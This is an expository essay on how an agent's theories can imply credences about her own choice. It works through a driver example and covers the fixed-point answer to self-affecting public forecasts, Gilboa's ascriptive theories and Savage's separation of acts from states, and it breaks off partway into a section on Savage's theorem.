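# Avoiding Circularity When an Agent's Theories Predict Its Own Choice

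## How beliefs about theories become beliefs about one's own choice

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she is uncertain about facts that affect the result. In its standard form, she holds beliefs of varying strength about the world, puts a value on each possible result, and picks the option with the best prospects. Her beliefs often rest on general theories about the weather, prices, or how people behave. A theory about how people like her choose also applies to her, so if she believes it to some degree, she has a belief about what she will choose while she is still choosing. That belief may give her a reason to choose differently, and choosing differently may give her a reason to doubt the theory. Much formal work on decisions avoids this circle by excluding the agent's present choice from the things she has beliefs about. Philosophers and economists disagree about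 whether this exclusion is justified and what its drawbacks are.

### A driver with two theories

Suppose a driver has to cross town by route *a* or route *b*. These are her acts, the options she is choosing between now. How well she does depends on how crowded each route is. Her car is one among thousands and makes no difference to the traffic, so the crowding is part of the state of the world, a full description of everything outside her control that affects the outcome.

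She has two theories about the traffic. A theory here is a hypothesis that assigns probabilities to events. According to T1, people in her position take *a* with probability 0.9, so *a* is crowded and *b* is clear. According to T2, they take *a* with probability 0.2, so *b* is crowded. The payoffs represent how much she values each outcome.

| Theory | Her credence | Probability that a person in her position takes *a* | Payoff of *a* | Payoff of *b* |
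|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 |
| T2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 12 | 0 |

Her credence in a theory is the degree to which she believes it, expressed as a probability. She compares the routes by their expected utility, the average of each route's possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. Route *a* has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 12 = 6, and route *b* has 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so she should take *a*. More generally, if *p* is her credence in T1, the expected utility of *a* is 12(1 − *p*) and that of *b* is 10*p*, so *a* is better as long as *p* is below 6/11, or about 0.545. Since she starts at 0.5, a modest increase in her credence in T1 would reverse the choice.

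### From the theories to the act, and back

The calculation made no use of the figures 0.9 and 0.2 except as an explanation of the traffic. But the driver is herself in her position, so the figures apply to her as well. Write P(*a*|T1) for the conditional probability of *a* given T1, that is, the probability of *a* on the supposition that T1 is true. The usual definition makes it a ratio: P(A|B) is the probability that A and B are both true, divided by the probability of B, provided that B has a probability above zero. It follows that the overall probability of *a* is the average of its probabilities under the two theories, weighted by her credence in each:

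P(*a*) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55.

This is an act credence, which is an agent's credence, while she deliberates, that she will perform a given act. In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, Liu and Price use the term for the belief of an agent who, while choosing whether to do something, thinks it 70% probable that she will do it. Alan Hájek calls the same thing an option-credence. The driver's 0.55 followed from her view about traffic, without her asking herself what she was likely to do.

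The driver might object that she knows herself better than any theory of drivers in general. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, allows that a slight inclination only the agent can detect is evidence about her choice, in addition to her past choices and the choices of similar people. Such evidence could move the driver's probability away from 0.55, but it would hardly leave her without one.

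The inference also runs in the other direction. Suppose she takes *a*, or becomes sure that she will. The standard rule for updating beliefs, conditionalization, requires that on learning some evidence her new credence in any proposition equal her old credence in it given that evidence. Before she learned anything, the probability that T1 is true and she takes *a* was 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so

P(T1|*a*) = 0.45 / 0.55 = 9/11, or about 0.82.

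Taking *a* is four and a half times as probable under T1 as under T2, and her credence moves accordingly. Taking *b* points the other way and does so more strongly, since it is eight times as probable under T2:

P(T1|*b*) = 0.05 / 0.45 = 1/9, or about 0.11.

Her car still has no influence on the traffic. Her choice is one more observation of how people in her position behave, and it is informative for the same reason a neighbour's choice would be. But the new credences change the expected utilities.

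| Where her deliberation stands | Credence in T1 | Value of *a* | Value of *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1/2 | 6 | 5 |
| Settled on *a* | 9/11 | 2.18 | 8.18 |
| Settled on *b* | 1/9 | 10.67 | 1.11 |

At the start *a* looks better, so she settles on *a*. She is now fairly sure that people like her take *a* and that *a* is therefore jammed. That makes *b* look better by six units, so she switches to *b*. Now she is fairly sure that people like her take *b*, and *a* looks better by more than nine units. Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, describes paradoxes like this in terms of inevitable regret, where whichever option the agent takes, the other seems better as soon as she has taken it.

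The trouble can begin before she has settled on a route. Let *q* be her act credence for *a*, and suppose that *q* changes as she deliberates while her credences in T1 given *a* and given *b* stay fixed at 9/11 and 1/9. Her credence in T1 is then 9*q*/11 + (1 − *q*)/9, which crosses the critical value of 6/11 when *q* reaches 43/70, or about 0.61. She began at 0.55, so a slight lean towards *a* is enough to make *b* the better route. At exactly 43/70 the two routes are equally good, which raises the question of whether some forecast of her choice could be a fixed point, one that stays true after she has reacted to it.

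### Certainty, probability and evidence

Objections to self-prediction in deliberation vary in strength and are easy to confuse. They may concern an agent being certain of what she will do, assigning it a probability short of certainty, or treating what she does as evidence about the world. The driver example shows how these three differ.

Certainty about what one will choose seems the hardest belief to combine with choosing. If the driver is already sure that she will take *a*, it is unclear what she is still deliberating about. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, uses "weak thesis" for the claim that an agent facing a choice does not assign probability one or zero to any of her options. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, objects that the thesis, worded this way, is too strong and false. The version that Hájek attributes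 to Levi requires only that the agent regard each option as a serious possibility, meaning one compatible with everything she fully believes. A rule against certainty does not help the driver, since probabilities of 0.55 and 0.62 both comply with it and her preference has flipped by 0.62.

A much more demanding position, Rabinowicz's "strong thesis", is that an agent facing a choice assigns no probabilities to her options. The driver's 0.55 violates this thesis, but it isn't what makes her reasoning circular. Suppose a second driver has the same payoffs and the same even split between two theories about where the traffic is, but both of her theories put her chance of taking *a* at 0.55. Her act credence is also 0.55. Because she is equally likely to take *a* under either theory, taking it gives her no evidence about the traffic, and her credence in each theory stays at 0.5. The routes remain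 worth 6 and 5 whichever way she leans, so her reasoning isn't circular even though she has an act credence.

The driver's act is evidence, then, because the two theories give it different probabilities, 0.9 and 0.2. Removing her credences about her acts would not help much if the probability of each act still depended on which theory is true. Gaifman makes a related point, which he credits to the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, about agents who maximize expected utility using probabilities conditional on each act. He notes that such an agent can redistribute probability among her acts as she likes without changing those conditional probabilities, provided that each act keeps some probability. If the driver's credence in *a* rises from 0.55 to 0.99, the probability of T1 given *a* is still 9/11.

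Philosophers in this debate do not always discuss the same thesis. Hájek attacks the thesis that a deliberating agent cannot rationally *have* credences about her options. Vavova, in a reply to him, introduces it as the view that a deliberating agent should not *take into account* evidence or predictions about what she is likely to do. Someone who holds the view Vavova describes could consistently let the driver keep her credence of 0.55, as long as she does not use it. Both formulations concern evidence about the act, whereas the driver's difficulty arises because her act is evidence about the traffic.

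Could she keep the evidence and do without the act credence? On the ratio definition she could not, since P(T1|*a*) has P(*a*) in its denominator. Rabinowicz thinks that this is too quick. An agent's probabilities may have gaps, and she may have a conditional probability given *a* with no probability for *a* itself, as long as the whole assignment could be completed consistently. But he adds a warning. If she has conditional probabilities running both ways, from acts to consequences and from consequences to acts, then together they determine the unconditional ones. His equations apply just as well to acts and theories. For the driver they read:

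P(*a*) = 0.9 × P(T1) + 0.2 × (1 − P(T1))

P(T1) = 9/11 × P(*a*) + 1/9 × (1 − P(*a*))

The only solution is P(*a*) = 0.55 and P(T1) = 0.5. A driver with these four conditional probabilities is committed to both values, even if she says she has no opinion about her choice or the theories.

### Three claims that cannot all hold

The difficulty can be put as a clash between three claims, each of which looks reasonable when taken alone:

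- The driver has definite credences over her theories.
- Her theories give probabilities to her own act.
- She has no act credence.

Her definite credences over the theories, combined with the probabilities the theories give to her act, yield a credence of 0.55 that she will perform it. The derivation assumes only that she obeys the rules of probability and accepts the theories' figures for her own case. Any consistent account of her situation must give up at least one of the claims, and the main responses in the literature differ over which.

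Hájek and Rabinowicz both allow the agent to have a credence about what she will do. Hájek thinks we should have allowed this from the start, since a deliberating agent is uncertain what she will do and probability is our best theory of uncertainty. Accepting the 0.55 removes the contradiction, but it does not by itself stop her preference from reversing each time she settles on an act. She also needs a rule about which of the shifting values should guide her.

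Others insist that an agent has no credences about her own acts, a position Spohn and the philosopher Isaac Levi have defended since 1977. If they also allow that theories of human behaviour cover the agent, it is harder for them to grant her credences over those theories, since these would constrain her credences about her acts. Hájek argues that the problem extends to other credences. Suppose he is deciding between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and believes that his wife will be worried if and only if he goes to Iraq. Any credence that she will be worried would fix his credence in going to Iraq at the same value, so if he may not have a credence in going, he may not have one about her worrying. The same holds for his credence about what a twin will choose, if he expects the twin to choose as he does. A mere correlation would still constrain his credence about his own choice, even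 where it does not fix it.

Hájek grants that his opponents can accept these consequences, but they create a serious problem for the driver. Without a credence in T1, she has no credence about which route is crowded, so she cannot calculate the 6 and the 5 that were supposed to guide her. It is also doubtful that her probability for *a* would be completely undefined. However she divided her belief between T1 and T2, that probability would lie between 0.2 and 0.9, so she can still rule out 0.95.

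The remaining possibility is to deny that the theories give probabilities to her act. She might read T1 and T2 as theories about *other* drivers, with no implications for her. This looks like the cheapest way out, and it may be, but she has to carry it through. Suppose she reads the theories in this restricted way and still thinks that finding herself on *b* would count heavily against T1, bringing it down to 1/9. An inequality that Gaifman derives applies here. Her credence in T1 is an average of what it would be given *a*, which is at most 1, and what it would be given *b*, so

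P(T1) ≤ P(*a*) + P(T1|*b*).

With 0.5 on the left and 1/9 on the right, P(*a*) must be at least 0.39. The same argument with T2 and *a* shows that P(*b*) is at least 0.32, so P(*a*) is at most 0.68. Any such dependence between the act and the traffic restricts her credence in the act to a range, whether or not the theories assign the act a probability. She can avoid this restriction only by treating her choice as no evidence about other drivers, although she thinks she is much like them.

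### An economic model that leaves the act out

In *Theories and Cases in Decisions under Uncertainty*, Gilboa, Minardi and Samuelson (2020) present an economic model of an agent who forms beliefs partly from general theories and partly by analogy with past cases. A case consists of a problem she faced, the act she chose, and the outcome that resulted. A theory takes her history of past cases, a new problem, and an act, and returns a probability for each possible outcome. Leaving the analogies aside, her belief that an act will lead to a certain outcome is the average of the theories' probabilities for that outcome, weighted by her credence in each theory.

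The act is an input, and no theory assigns it a probability. In this format, the driver's T1 would shrink to two conditional forecasts: a jam if she takes *a*, and a clear road if she takes *b*. The 0.9 might remain as background that explains why *a* is jammed, but not as a forecast about her. The law of total probability then yields no act credence, because the theories supply no act probabilities to average. Gilboa and colleagues thus keep definite credences over theories, do without act credences, and give up theories that predict the agent.

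Their learning rule also ignores the act as evidence. After each case, the agent multiplies her credence in each theory by the probability it gave to the observed outcome given her act, but not by the probability it gave to the act itself. She then rescales her credences to sum to one. A driver who followed this rule and settled on *a* would keep her credence in T1 at 0.5, and *a* would still be worth 6 and *b* 5, until she met the traffic. If she then ran into a jam, her credence in T1 would rise to 1. The omission does her no lasting harm, because the state of the road reveals which theory is true. Where outcomes are noisier, an agent who updates this way ignores evidence from her own acts that an onlooker with the same theories of human behaviour could use.

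Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that their theories predict neither the problems the agent will meet nor the acts she will choose. They regard the limit on problems as easy to lift, since theories could also forecast the agent's circumstances and be penalized for wrong forecasts, as they already are for outcomes. They call the limit on acts inherent to the model. If the theories assigned probabilities to acts, an agent with beliefs over theories would have beliefs about the act she is about to take, which is "a type of circularity that we would like to avoid". They add that avoiding it is standard in decision theory, and offer no further argument. The precedent they have in mind is the framework that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954, in which acts are functions from states of the world to outcomes and the agent's beliefs concern the states.

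Gilboa's *Can Free Choice Be Known?* raised a similar worry much earlier. It starts from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would do better if both cooperated. Some have argued that rational and identical players should therefore cooperate, and Gilboa takes the example to point to a possible inconsistency in standard formulations of knowledge and decision. He advises anyone formalizing "choice" or "rationality" to avoid assuming knowledge of one's own choice. His advice concerns only knowledge, whereas the 2020 model leaves out probabilities as well.

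The later paper uses the same game, repeated a fixed number of times. Here a theory is a strategy of the *other* player, and it gives the outcome of whatever the agent might do. Gilboa and colleagues suppose that both players start with the same credences over these theories. Under their further assumptions, either both players defect throughout, or both cooperate until the last round and then defect. An onlooker who knew the set-up could thus predict either player by watching the other. A player who noticed the symmetry could similarly reason from her own inclination to defect to her opponent's, much as the driver reasons from her route to the traffic. But this reasoning would have to start from a probability for her own move, and the theories available to her in the model don't contain one.

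## 1928–1954: public forecasts and the fixed-point answer

Economists first met the driver's difficulty in public forecasts. If a newspaper prints the share of drivers who will take route *a* tomorrow, some drivers read it and change their plans, which makes the printed share wrong. If the newspaper allows for this and prints a different share, drivers react to that one instead. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, trace this regress to a 1928 book on economic forecasting by the Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern. They write that the regress led people to believe that correct public prediction might be impossible in the social sciences.

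### Morgenstern on foresight

Morgenstern illustrated the regress with Sherlock Holmes, who is fleeing from Professor Moriarty by train. If Holmes decides to ride to Dover, Moriarty will try to catch him there. Holmes should foresee this and get off at an intermediate station. But Moriarty can foresee that too, which gives Holmes a reason to go on to Dover after all. The regress never ends because Holmes can reach any conclusion that Moriarty reaches about his move, and then has a reason to do something else.

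Morgenstern used Holmes and Moriarty again in his 1935 article "Perfect Foresight and Economic Equilibrium". Economists had recognised that people's plans fit together only if people correctly foresee the prices on which those plans depend. *Correct Foresight, Perfect Foresight, and Intertemporal Equilibrium* (2017) presents the article as a strident dismissal of the assumption of perfect foresight, on the ground that it credits people with impossible intellectual powers. The Holmes story supports a different complaint: prices depend on what people do, and what they do depends on what they foresee, so to foresee a price one must foresee what other people foresee, including what they foresee about oneself. Greater intelligence would not help, because the regress is kept going by the extreme cleverness of both Holmes and Moriarty.

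### The answer of 1954

The sociologist Robert Merton revived the subject in 1948 with his work on self-fulfilling prophecies, and two papers of 1954 tried to settle it. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, analysed forecasts of a commodity's price. The social scientist Herbert Simon analysed election polls, which may draw voters towards the leading candidate or towards the one who is behind. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, states their shared argument concisely. A forecast is private if the forecaster keeps it to himself and public if he announces it. If R(*x*) is what happens after he announces *x*, the public forecast is correct when *x* = R(*x*), that is, when *x* is a fixed point of R.

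In the commodity market, suppliers base their output on the price they expect, and the forecast affects that expectation. The market price is therefore a function of the announced price. Both 1954 papers use a theorem of L. E. J. Brouwer to show that this function has a fixed point. For a single quantity, the theorem is that if a function R is continuous (has no jumps) on a closed interval, and its values stay within that interval, then some *x* in the interval satisfies *x* = R(*x*).

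The proof is short when *x* is a share between 0 and 1. The actual share R(*x*) cannot be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1, so the gap R(*x*) − *x* is at least zero when *x* = 0 and at most zero when *x* = 1. Since the gap changes without jumps, it must equal zero for some *x* from 0 to 1.

Suppose that when the newspaper forecasts that a share *x* of drivers will take road *a*, the share who actually take it is R(*x*) = 0.9 − 0.7*x*. If the newspaper predicts an empty road, 90% of drivers take it, and if it predicts that every driver will take it, 20% do.

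| Published forecast for *a* | Share that then takes *a* |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.76 |
| 9/17, or about 0.53 | 9/17 |
| 0.55 | 0.515 |
| 0.90 | 0.27 |

Setting *x* = 0.9 − 0.7*x* gives 1.7*x* = 0.9, so *x* = 9/17. If the newspaper prints that forecast and every driver believes it, it will still come true.

A forecaster could also find the correct forecast by trial and error. If he prints 0.55, he sees 0.515; if he then prints 0.515, he sees about 0.54; and each error is 70% of the one before, in the opposite direction. The philosopher Roger Buck thought that the theorem depended on such corrections converging. Grunberg and Modigliani replied that he had misunderstood it, though they called the mistake tempting. Buck was wrong because a correct forecast can exist even when the corrections don't converge. If R(*x*) = 1 − *x*, corrected forecasts starting from 0.6 alternate between 0.4 and 0.6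 forever, yet a forecast of 0.5 is correct. The theorem establishes that a correct forecast exists, and a forecaster who knows R can solve for it without publishing wrong forecasts first. This also answers Morgenstern, since the correct forecast does not have to be the last step of his regress, which may never end.

This answer includes people's acts in the forecast. The newspaper predicts what drivers will do, taking into account how they will respond to the prediction. A driver who considers herself typical could even adopt 9/17 as her act credence without making the forecast false. Gilboa, Minardi and Samuelson avoid the circle, whereas Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon accept it and look for a forecast that stays true after people react to it. However, their forecast is about the crowd and does not predict whether any particular driver will be among the nine in seventeen.

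### A contrarian who falsifies every forecast

When the forecast is about one person, the reaction can easily jump. For example, a contrarian might take *a* exactly when the published probability that she will do so is at most 0.5. If the forecast is 0.5 or lower, she is certain to take *a* and the correct figure would have been 1, while if it is higher, she is certain to take *b* and the correct figure would have been 0, so no forecast is correct. The theorem does not apply because R drops from 1 to 0 just past 0.5 without passing through the values in between.

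A correct forecast becomes possible if she may randomise. If she tosses a coin on hearing exactly 0.5, and otherwise behaves as before, then 0.5 is correct. Morgenstern later gave an answer of this kind in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), written with the mathematician John von Neumann. In the simplest version of the chase, it matters only whether the two men get off at the same station. If each picks his station by a coin toss, neither gains anything by learning how the other chooses.

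But randomising has to be something the person is willing to do. If the driver with two theories adopted each published forecast as her act credence, she would be a contrarian with her threshold at 43/70, the value at which her preference switches. A forecast of exactly 43/70 would leave her indifferent, and it would be correct only if she then took *a* with exactly that probability. Her indifference gives her no reason to choose that probability over any other. (Whether she could settle on such a value by deliberating, with no forecaster involved, is a question that decision theorists took up later.)

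A crowd of contrarians is easier to predict than a single contrarian. If many thousands of drivers have thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1, then after a forecast of *x*, those with thresholds at or above *x* take *a*, which is a share of about 1 − *x*. A forecast of 0.5 is then correct to within a few cars, even though no driver chooses at random.

### What the forecaster needs

Continuity guarantees that a correct forecast exists, but the forecaster still has to find it. Palacio-Vera points out that this requires knowing the whole of R, including how far people will believe the forecaster, and each degree of belief has its own correct forecast. Suppose that half of the drivers ignore the newspaper and take *a* 90% of the time. The reaction becomes 0.9 − 0.35*x*, and the correct forecast moves from 9/17 to 2/3. If the newspaper still printed 9/17, about 71% of drivers would take *a*.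 Palacio-Vera thinks these requirements are so demanding that forecasters may never discover the correct forecast even where it exists. He also cites a 1964 extension by Rothschild, who used the cobweb model, a standard account of how farm prices swing from season to season. In that model, the price settled down in ever smaller swings when the public forecast was perfect and the right stability conditions held, but it never reached equilibrium when the forecast was imperfect.

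A forecaster who is uncertain about R may also have reason to publish something other than the fixed point, even if he is scored only on accuracy. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) analyses a forecaster who tries to minimise his squared error when someone will act on his forecast. If he knows the reaction exactly, he corrects for it in full and his forecast is unbiased, but otherwise it is generally biased. In the driver example, suppose the coefficient in R is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9, so that it still averages 0.7. Printing 9/17 is right on average, but printing about 0.522 gives a smaller expected squared error, even though the expected share is then about 0.534. This is because the unknown coefficient multiplies the forecast, so a lower forecast makes the share vary less. A commenter on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* describes a similar incentive,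 in which a forecaster who can influence the outcome scores better both by being accurate and by making the outcome easier to predict.

More than one forecast may also be correct. Suppose voters like to back a winner, and a candidate forecast to get a share *x* of the vote actually gets 3*x*² − 2*x*³. Any of the forecasts 0, 1/2 and 1 would then come true. The theorem does not determine which one to publish, and if everyone believed the pollster, the pollster's choice would decide the election.

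Palacio-Vera's own model divides people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, as in traffic jams, and "trackers", who do the same, as in bank runs. Both revise their expectations after errors. With enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster does not know how far people believe him. This is more favourable than the 1954 result, which assumed that he did know. If everyone is a tracker and believes the forecast completely, a public forecast can be correct even where no private one could have been, so the forecaster's main problem is being believed. The driver's town is full of hermits, so the first result favours a forecaster who wants to predict its traffic without influencing it.

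### Objections to the proofs

Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied Grunberg and Modigliani's question in a more general model, where many goods are exchanged under uncertainty. He found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data. The 1954 theorem still holds, but Jordan's result makes its conditions seem more restrictive than they do for a single price.

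A more basic complaint is that Brouwer's theorem requires continuous quantities, whereas votes and choices come in whole numbers. The cosmologist John Barrow (1998) wrote in a letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, titled *In short*, that the theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". He was answering Steven Durlauf, who had written in a review of Barrow's book *Impossibility* that this criticism completely missed the point about self-consistent prediction.

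The objection matters little in a town of 1,000 drivers. Let the number who take *a* be 1,000 × R(*x*), rounded to the nearest whole driver. If the newspaper predicts 529, then 530 drivers take *a*. If it predicts 530, then 529 do. Barrow is correct about the theorem, since no whole number is exactly right, but the best forecast is off by only one driver. With only one driver in the town, the same rounding reproduces the contrarian, and the forecast is completely wrong. Simon's argument holds approximately for large electorates whose members do not all switch at the same point, but it is much less help to an individual trying to predict her own choice.

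*Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) contains a broader objection. Simon had wanted to answer critics who held that social science differs in kind from physics because its predictions interfere with what they describe. According to the article, the mathematics does not refute them, since the real burden of his proof is "protosociological". This is partly right, because the theorem applies only if there is a definite function R, and whether people react to forecasts regularly enough for R to exist is a question about people. But Simon needed only to show that interference by itself does not rule out correct prediction, which the theorem does if R exists. He replied in the same journal that year. The argument continued into the 1990s, when Henshel (1995) offered a social-psychological critique in *The Grunberg/Modigliani and Simon possibility theorem* and Simon (1997)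 returned to the question in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction*.

### Theories that survive being told

The economist Itzhak Gilboa extended the idea from forecasts to theories. In *Rationality and Ascriptive Science* (1991), he calls a descriptive theory "ascriptive" if it can become common knowledge among the people it describes and remain valid. Common knowledge means that everyone knows the theory, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In *Problems in Decision Theory* (2011), he defines an ascriptive theory more loosely as one that is robust to its own publication.

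Neither of the driver's theories passes this test if the other drivers react as in the table. If T1 were published, with its figure of 0.9, only 27% of them would take *a*, and if T2 were published, with its figure of 0.2, 76% would. A theory that put the share at 9/17 would pass. Part of the driver's trouble is that she divides her belief between two theories, neither of which would stay true if it were widely believed.

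The 1991 paper also discusses an "impossibility theorem" that Gilboa attributes to Dostoyevsky. The attribution fits the narrator of *Notes from Underground*, who insists that a man shown a calculation of his own behaviour would go mad on purpose to escape it. No theory that predicts a definite act could be ascriptive for such a person.

Gilboa similarly defines a mode of behaviour as rational for someone if she does not wish to change it after seeing an analysis of it. He imagines two people whose choices between gambles violate a standard axiom of expected utility. A theorist explains the axiom to both. One understands and wants to change her choice, so her behaviour was irrational by her own standards. The other does not follow the explanation and has no wish to change, so that person's behaviour counts as rational. If a theory predicted that both would violate the axiom, and both were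 told about it, the prediction would remain correct only for the person who did not understand.

The driver's choice of *a*, however, may have been rational even though T1, the theory that predicted it, is not ascriptive because it fails once she hears it. Gilboa excludes new factual information from his test of rationality, so someone who regrets a lost bet may still have been rational to make it. Likewise, a driver who hears T1, believes it and switches to *b* has learned where the traffic is, so her switch doesn't show that her earlier choice was irrational.

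## 1954: Savage keeps acts out of the states of the world

Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* appeared in 1954, the same year as the fixed-point arguments of Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon, which dealt with forecasts that cover the choices of the people who hear them. Savage, by contrast, described decisions so that the agent cannot state a forecast of her own choice. Most formal theories of choice under uncertainty since then have used his description or a close variant, so it is the most common way to avoid the driver's circle.

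### States, consequences and acts

Karni, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2022), in *David Schmeidler’s contributions to decision theory*, describe the framework as a set S of states of the world, a set X of consequences, and a set of acts. The states are mutually exclusive, and together they cover everything relevant to the payoffs that the agent neither knows nor controls. An act is a function from S to X, assigning one consequence to each state. Any set of states is an event, and only events have probabilities.

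If the agent's preferences between acts satisfy Savage's axioms, she ranks acts as though she were calculating

V(*f*) = Σ P(*s*) × u(*f*(*s*)),

where P(*s*) is the probability of state *s*, *f*(*s*) is the consequence of act *f* in that state, and u is the utility of the consequence. (Savage's proof requires infinitely many states, so his version has an integral instead of a sum.)

Savage's own example is an omelet. A man finds five good eggs in a bowl and has to decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. Machina (2003), in *States of the World and the State of Decision Theory*, lays out the problem like this:

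| Act | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, five good eggs destroyed |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, one good egg destroyed | Five-egg omelet |

The man may be 90% confident that the egg is good, but the framework cannot represent him as 90% confident that he will break it into the bowl. It contains only four events: the egg is good, it is rotten, it is one or the other, and it is neither, which is impossible. "He breaks it into the bowl" is not one of these events, because he could do so or not in either state.

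Savage treated acts as functions from states to consequences because, he argued, there would be no point in distinguishing two acts with the same consequences in every state (quoted in Karni, 2017, *States of nature and the nature of states*). How likely the agent is to perform an act is not one of its consequences, so it is not part of the act's definition.

### The driver's choice in Savage's form

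The driver's problem goes into this form in four steps.

1. Write down the states. In *s*₁ route *a* is crowded and *b* is clear, and in *s*₂ it is the other way round.
2. Write down the consequences and their utilities: a jam on either route (0), a clear run on *b* (10), and a clear run on *a* (12).
3. Write each route as a function. Route *a* gives a jam in *s*₁ and a clear run in *s*₂, while *b* gives a clear run in *s*₁ and a jam in *s*₂.
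4. Keep what each theory implies about the traffic and delete what it implies about her. T1 then amounts to *s*₁ and T2 to *s*₂, so her even split between the theories gives each state a probability of 0.5.

T1 can keep its figure of 0.9 for the other drivers, because their choices are outside her control and so may be part of a state. Only the claim that she herself has a 0.9 chance of taking *a* must be dropped. Savage's formula then gives 6 for *a* and 5 for *b*, the values she started with, so she takes *a*. These values no longer change, because a credence in *s*₁ given that she takes *a* would require an event "she takes *a*", and Savage's framework has no such event. She therefore cannot arrive at the 2.18 and 8.18 that made her switch to *b*. Of the three claims that could not all hold, she keeps the first two, that she has credences over theories and that she has no act credence,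 and gives up the third, that the theories apply to her.

### A state as a list of what each act would bring

So far the states have been given. The economist Kenneth Arrow described a state as a description of the world so complete that anyone who knew it would know the consequence of every action. Peter Fishburn in 1970, David Schmeidler and Peter Wakker in 1987, and Edi Karni and Schmeidler in 1991 defined states in a way that fits this description literally. They started from a set A of acts and a set C of consequences, and defined a state as a list that pairs every act with one consequence. The number of possible lists is the number of consequences raised to the power of the number of acts.

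Schipper (2016), in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, gives an example with two acts, owning a firm or not owning it, and two consequences, $100 or nothing. This yields 2² = 4 states:

| Act | *s*₁ | *s*₂ | *s*₃ | *s*₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own the firm | $100 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Don't own it | $100 | $0 | $100 | $0 |

The driver also gets four states, since each of her two routes may be clear or jammed. Her theories cover only the two states in which exactly one route is clear. Suppose she gives a probability of 0.1 to both routes being clear, 0.1 to both being jammed, and 0.4 to each of the other two states. The routes are still worth 6 and 5, because a route's value depends only on the total probability of the states in which it is clear.

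The construction leaves the agent's act out of the states. Each state specifies what would happen on *a* and what would happen on *b*, but not which route she takes. Karni calls such states lists of counterfactuals. His example is a patient who has surgery at Johns Hopkins and can never find out how the same operation would have gone at the Mayo Clinic. Likewise, a driver who meets a jam on *a* learns that one of two states holds, but not which.

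Karni considers the construction's flexibility an important advantage, because the set of states can be redrawn to include a newly discovered act or consequence. The agent, not the observer, also decides which states are possible. In the omelet problem, inspecting the egg in the bowl might give a different result from inspecting it in the saucer. This gives four states, which reduce to Savage's two only if the man himself thinks that inspection never fails.

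Every state on such a list is compatible with every act, but an act can still be evidence about the state. The driver can think both that *a* might be jammed whichever way she goes and that her taking *a* makes a jam there more likely. She cannot express the second thought in Savage's framework. Newcomb's problem, a later puzzle about an agent whose choice someone has already predicted, depends on the same distinction between compatibility and evidence.

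### Exempting oneself from a theory

Because Savage's states exclude the driver's own acts, she can learn from her neighbour's choice of route but not from her own, even though she considers the two of them equally typical. The neighbour's route is outside the driver's control, so a state can include it. If she sees the neighbour set off on *a*, her credence in T1 rises from 0.5 to 9/11, and *b* becomes the better route by 8.18 to 2.18. If she sets off on *a* herself, her credence stays at 0.5.

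But she has a good reply. If she always follows Savage's rule, her calculation starts from the same credences whether T1 or T2 is true, so she takes *a* either way. An onlooker could then learn nothing about the traffic from her choice, and she would be right to treat herself as an exception to the figures of 0.9 and 0.2. Across many towns, half of them like T1 and half like T2, she would average 6 by taking *a* and 5 by taking *b*.

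The reply works only if few people reason as she does. If everyone in her position had the same credences and followed the same rule, they would all take *a* and sit in the jam. T2, under which only a fifth of them take *a*, could not be true of such people. She therefore has to believe that she differs in some way from the drivers her theories describe, and Savage's axioms give her no reason to believe this.

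The exemption may also end quickly. Once she has turned onto *a*, she can no longer control that turn, so a new set of states can include it. Suppose a side road leads across to *b*. If she treats this junction as a new decision and counts her first turn as evidence, her credence in T1 rises to 9/11 and she crosses over, although she has seen no traffic. She can avoid this by planning the whole journey as one decision, because then both turns are part of her act and neither is ever an event. Karni describes a similar choice between using one set of states for all decisions, which forces an agent's beliefs to be consistent across them, and using a separate set for each decision, which does not.

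### Acts that affect the world

Savage's states must also not depend on what the agent does. This requirement holds for a driver whose car makes no difference to the traffic, but it fails in many ordinary decisions. Suppose a hurricane is coming and a householder can fit shutters at a cost of 5. Damage would cost her 100, and its probability is 0.1 with shutters and 0.6 without them. If she takes "damage" and "no damage" as her states, going without shutters is better by 5 in each. She would therefore never fit shutters, even though they make damage much less likely.

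The better states specify both what would happen with shutters and what would happen without them. Fitting shutters is then worth −5 − 0.1 × 100 = −15, and not fitting them is worth −0.6 × 100 = −60. With states defined this way, Savage's framework can handle an act that changes the world.

But the householder now needs beliefs that nobody can fully check, such as how probable it is that the house would be damaged without shutters and undamaged with them. The figures of 0.1 and 0.6 only place this probability between 0.5 and 0.6, and no one can observe the same house in the same storm both with and without shutters. Savage's P must give this probability an exact value, though the householder can decide without one. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided listing what would happen under each act by putting acts among the events. The textbook chapter *Decision Theory* explains that his theory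 covers states that depend probabilistically on acts.

### Credences that Savage's theorem cannot reach

Savage's theorem connects beliefs with choices. Karni and colleagues explain the connection through bets. An agent who would rather win a prize if event E happens than if event F happens shows that she thinks E is more probable.

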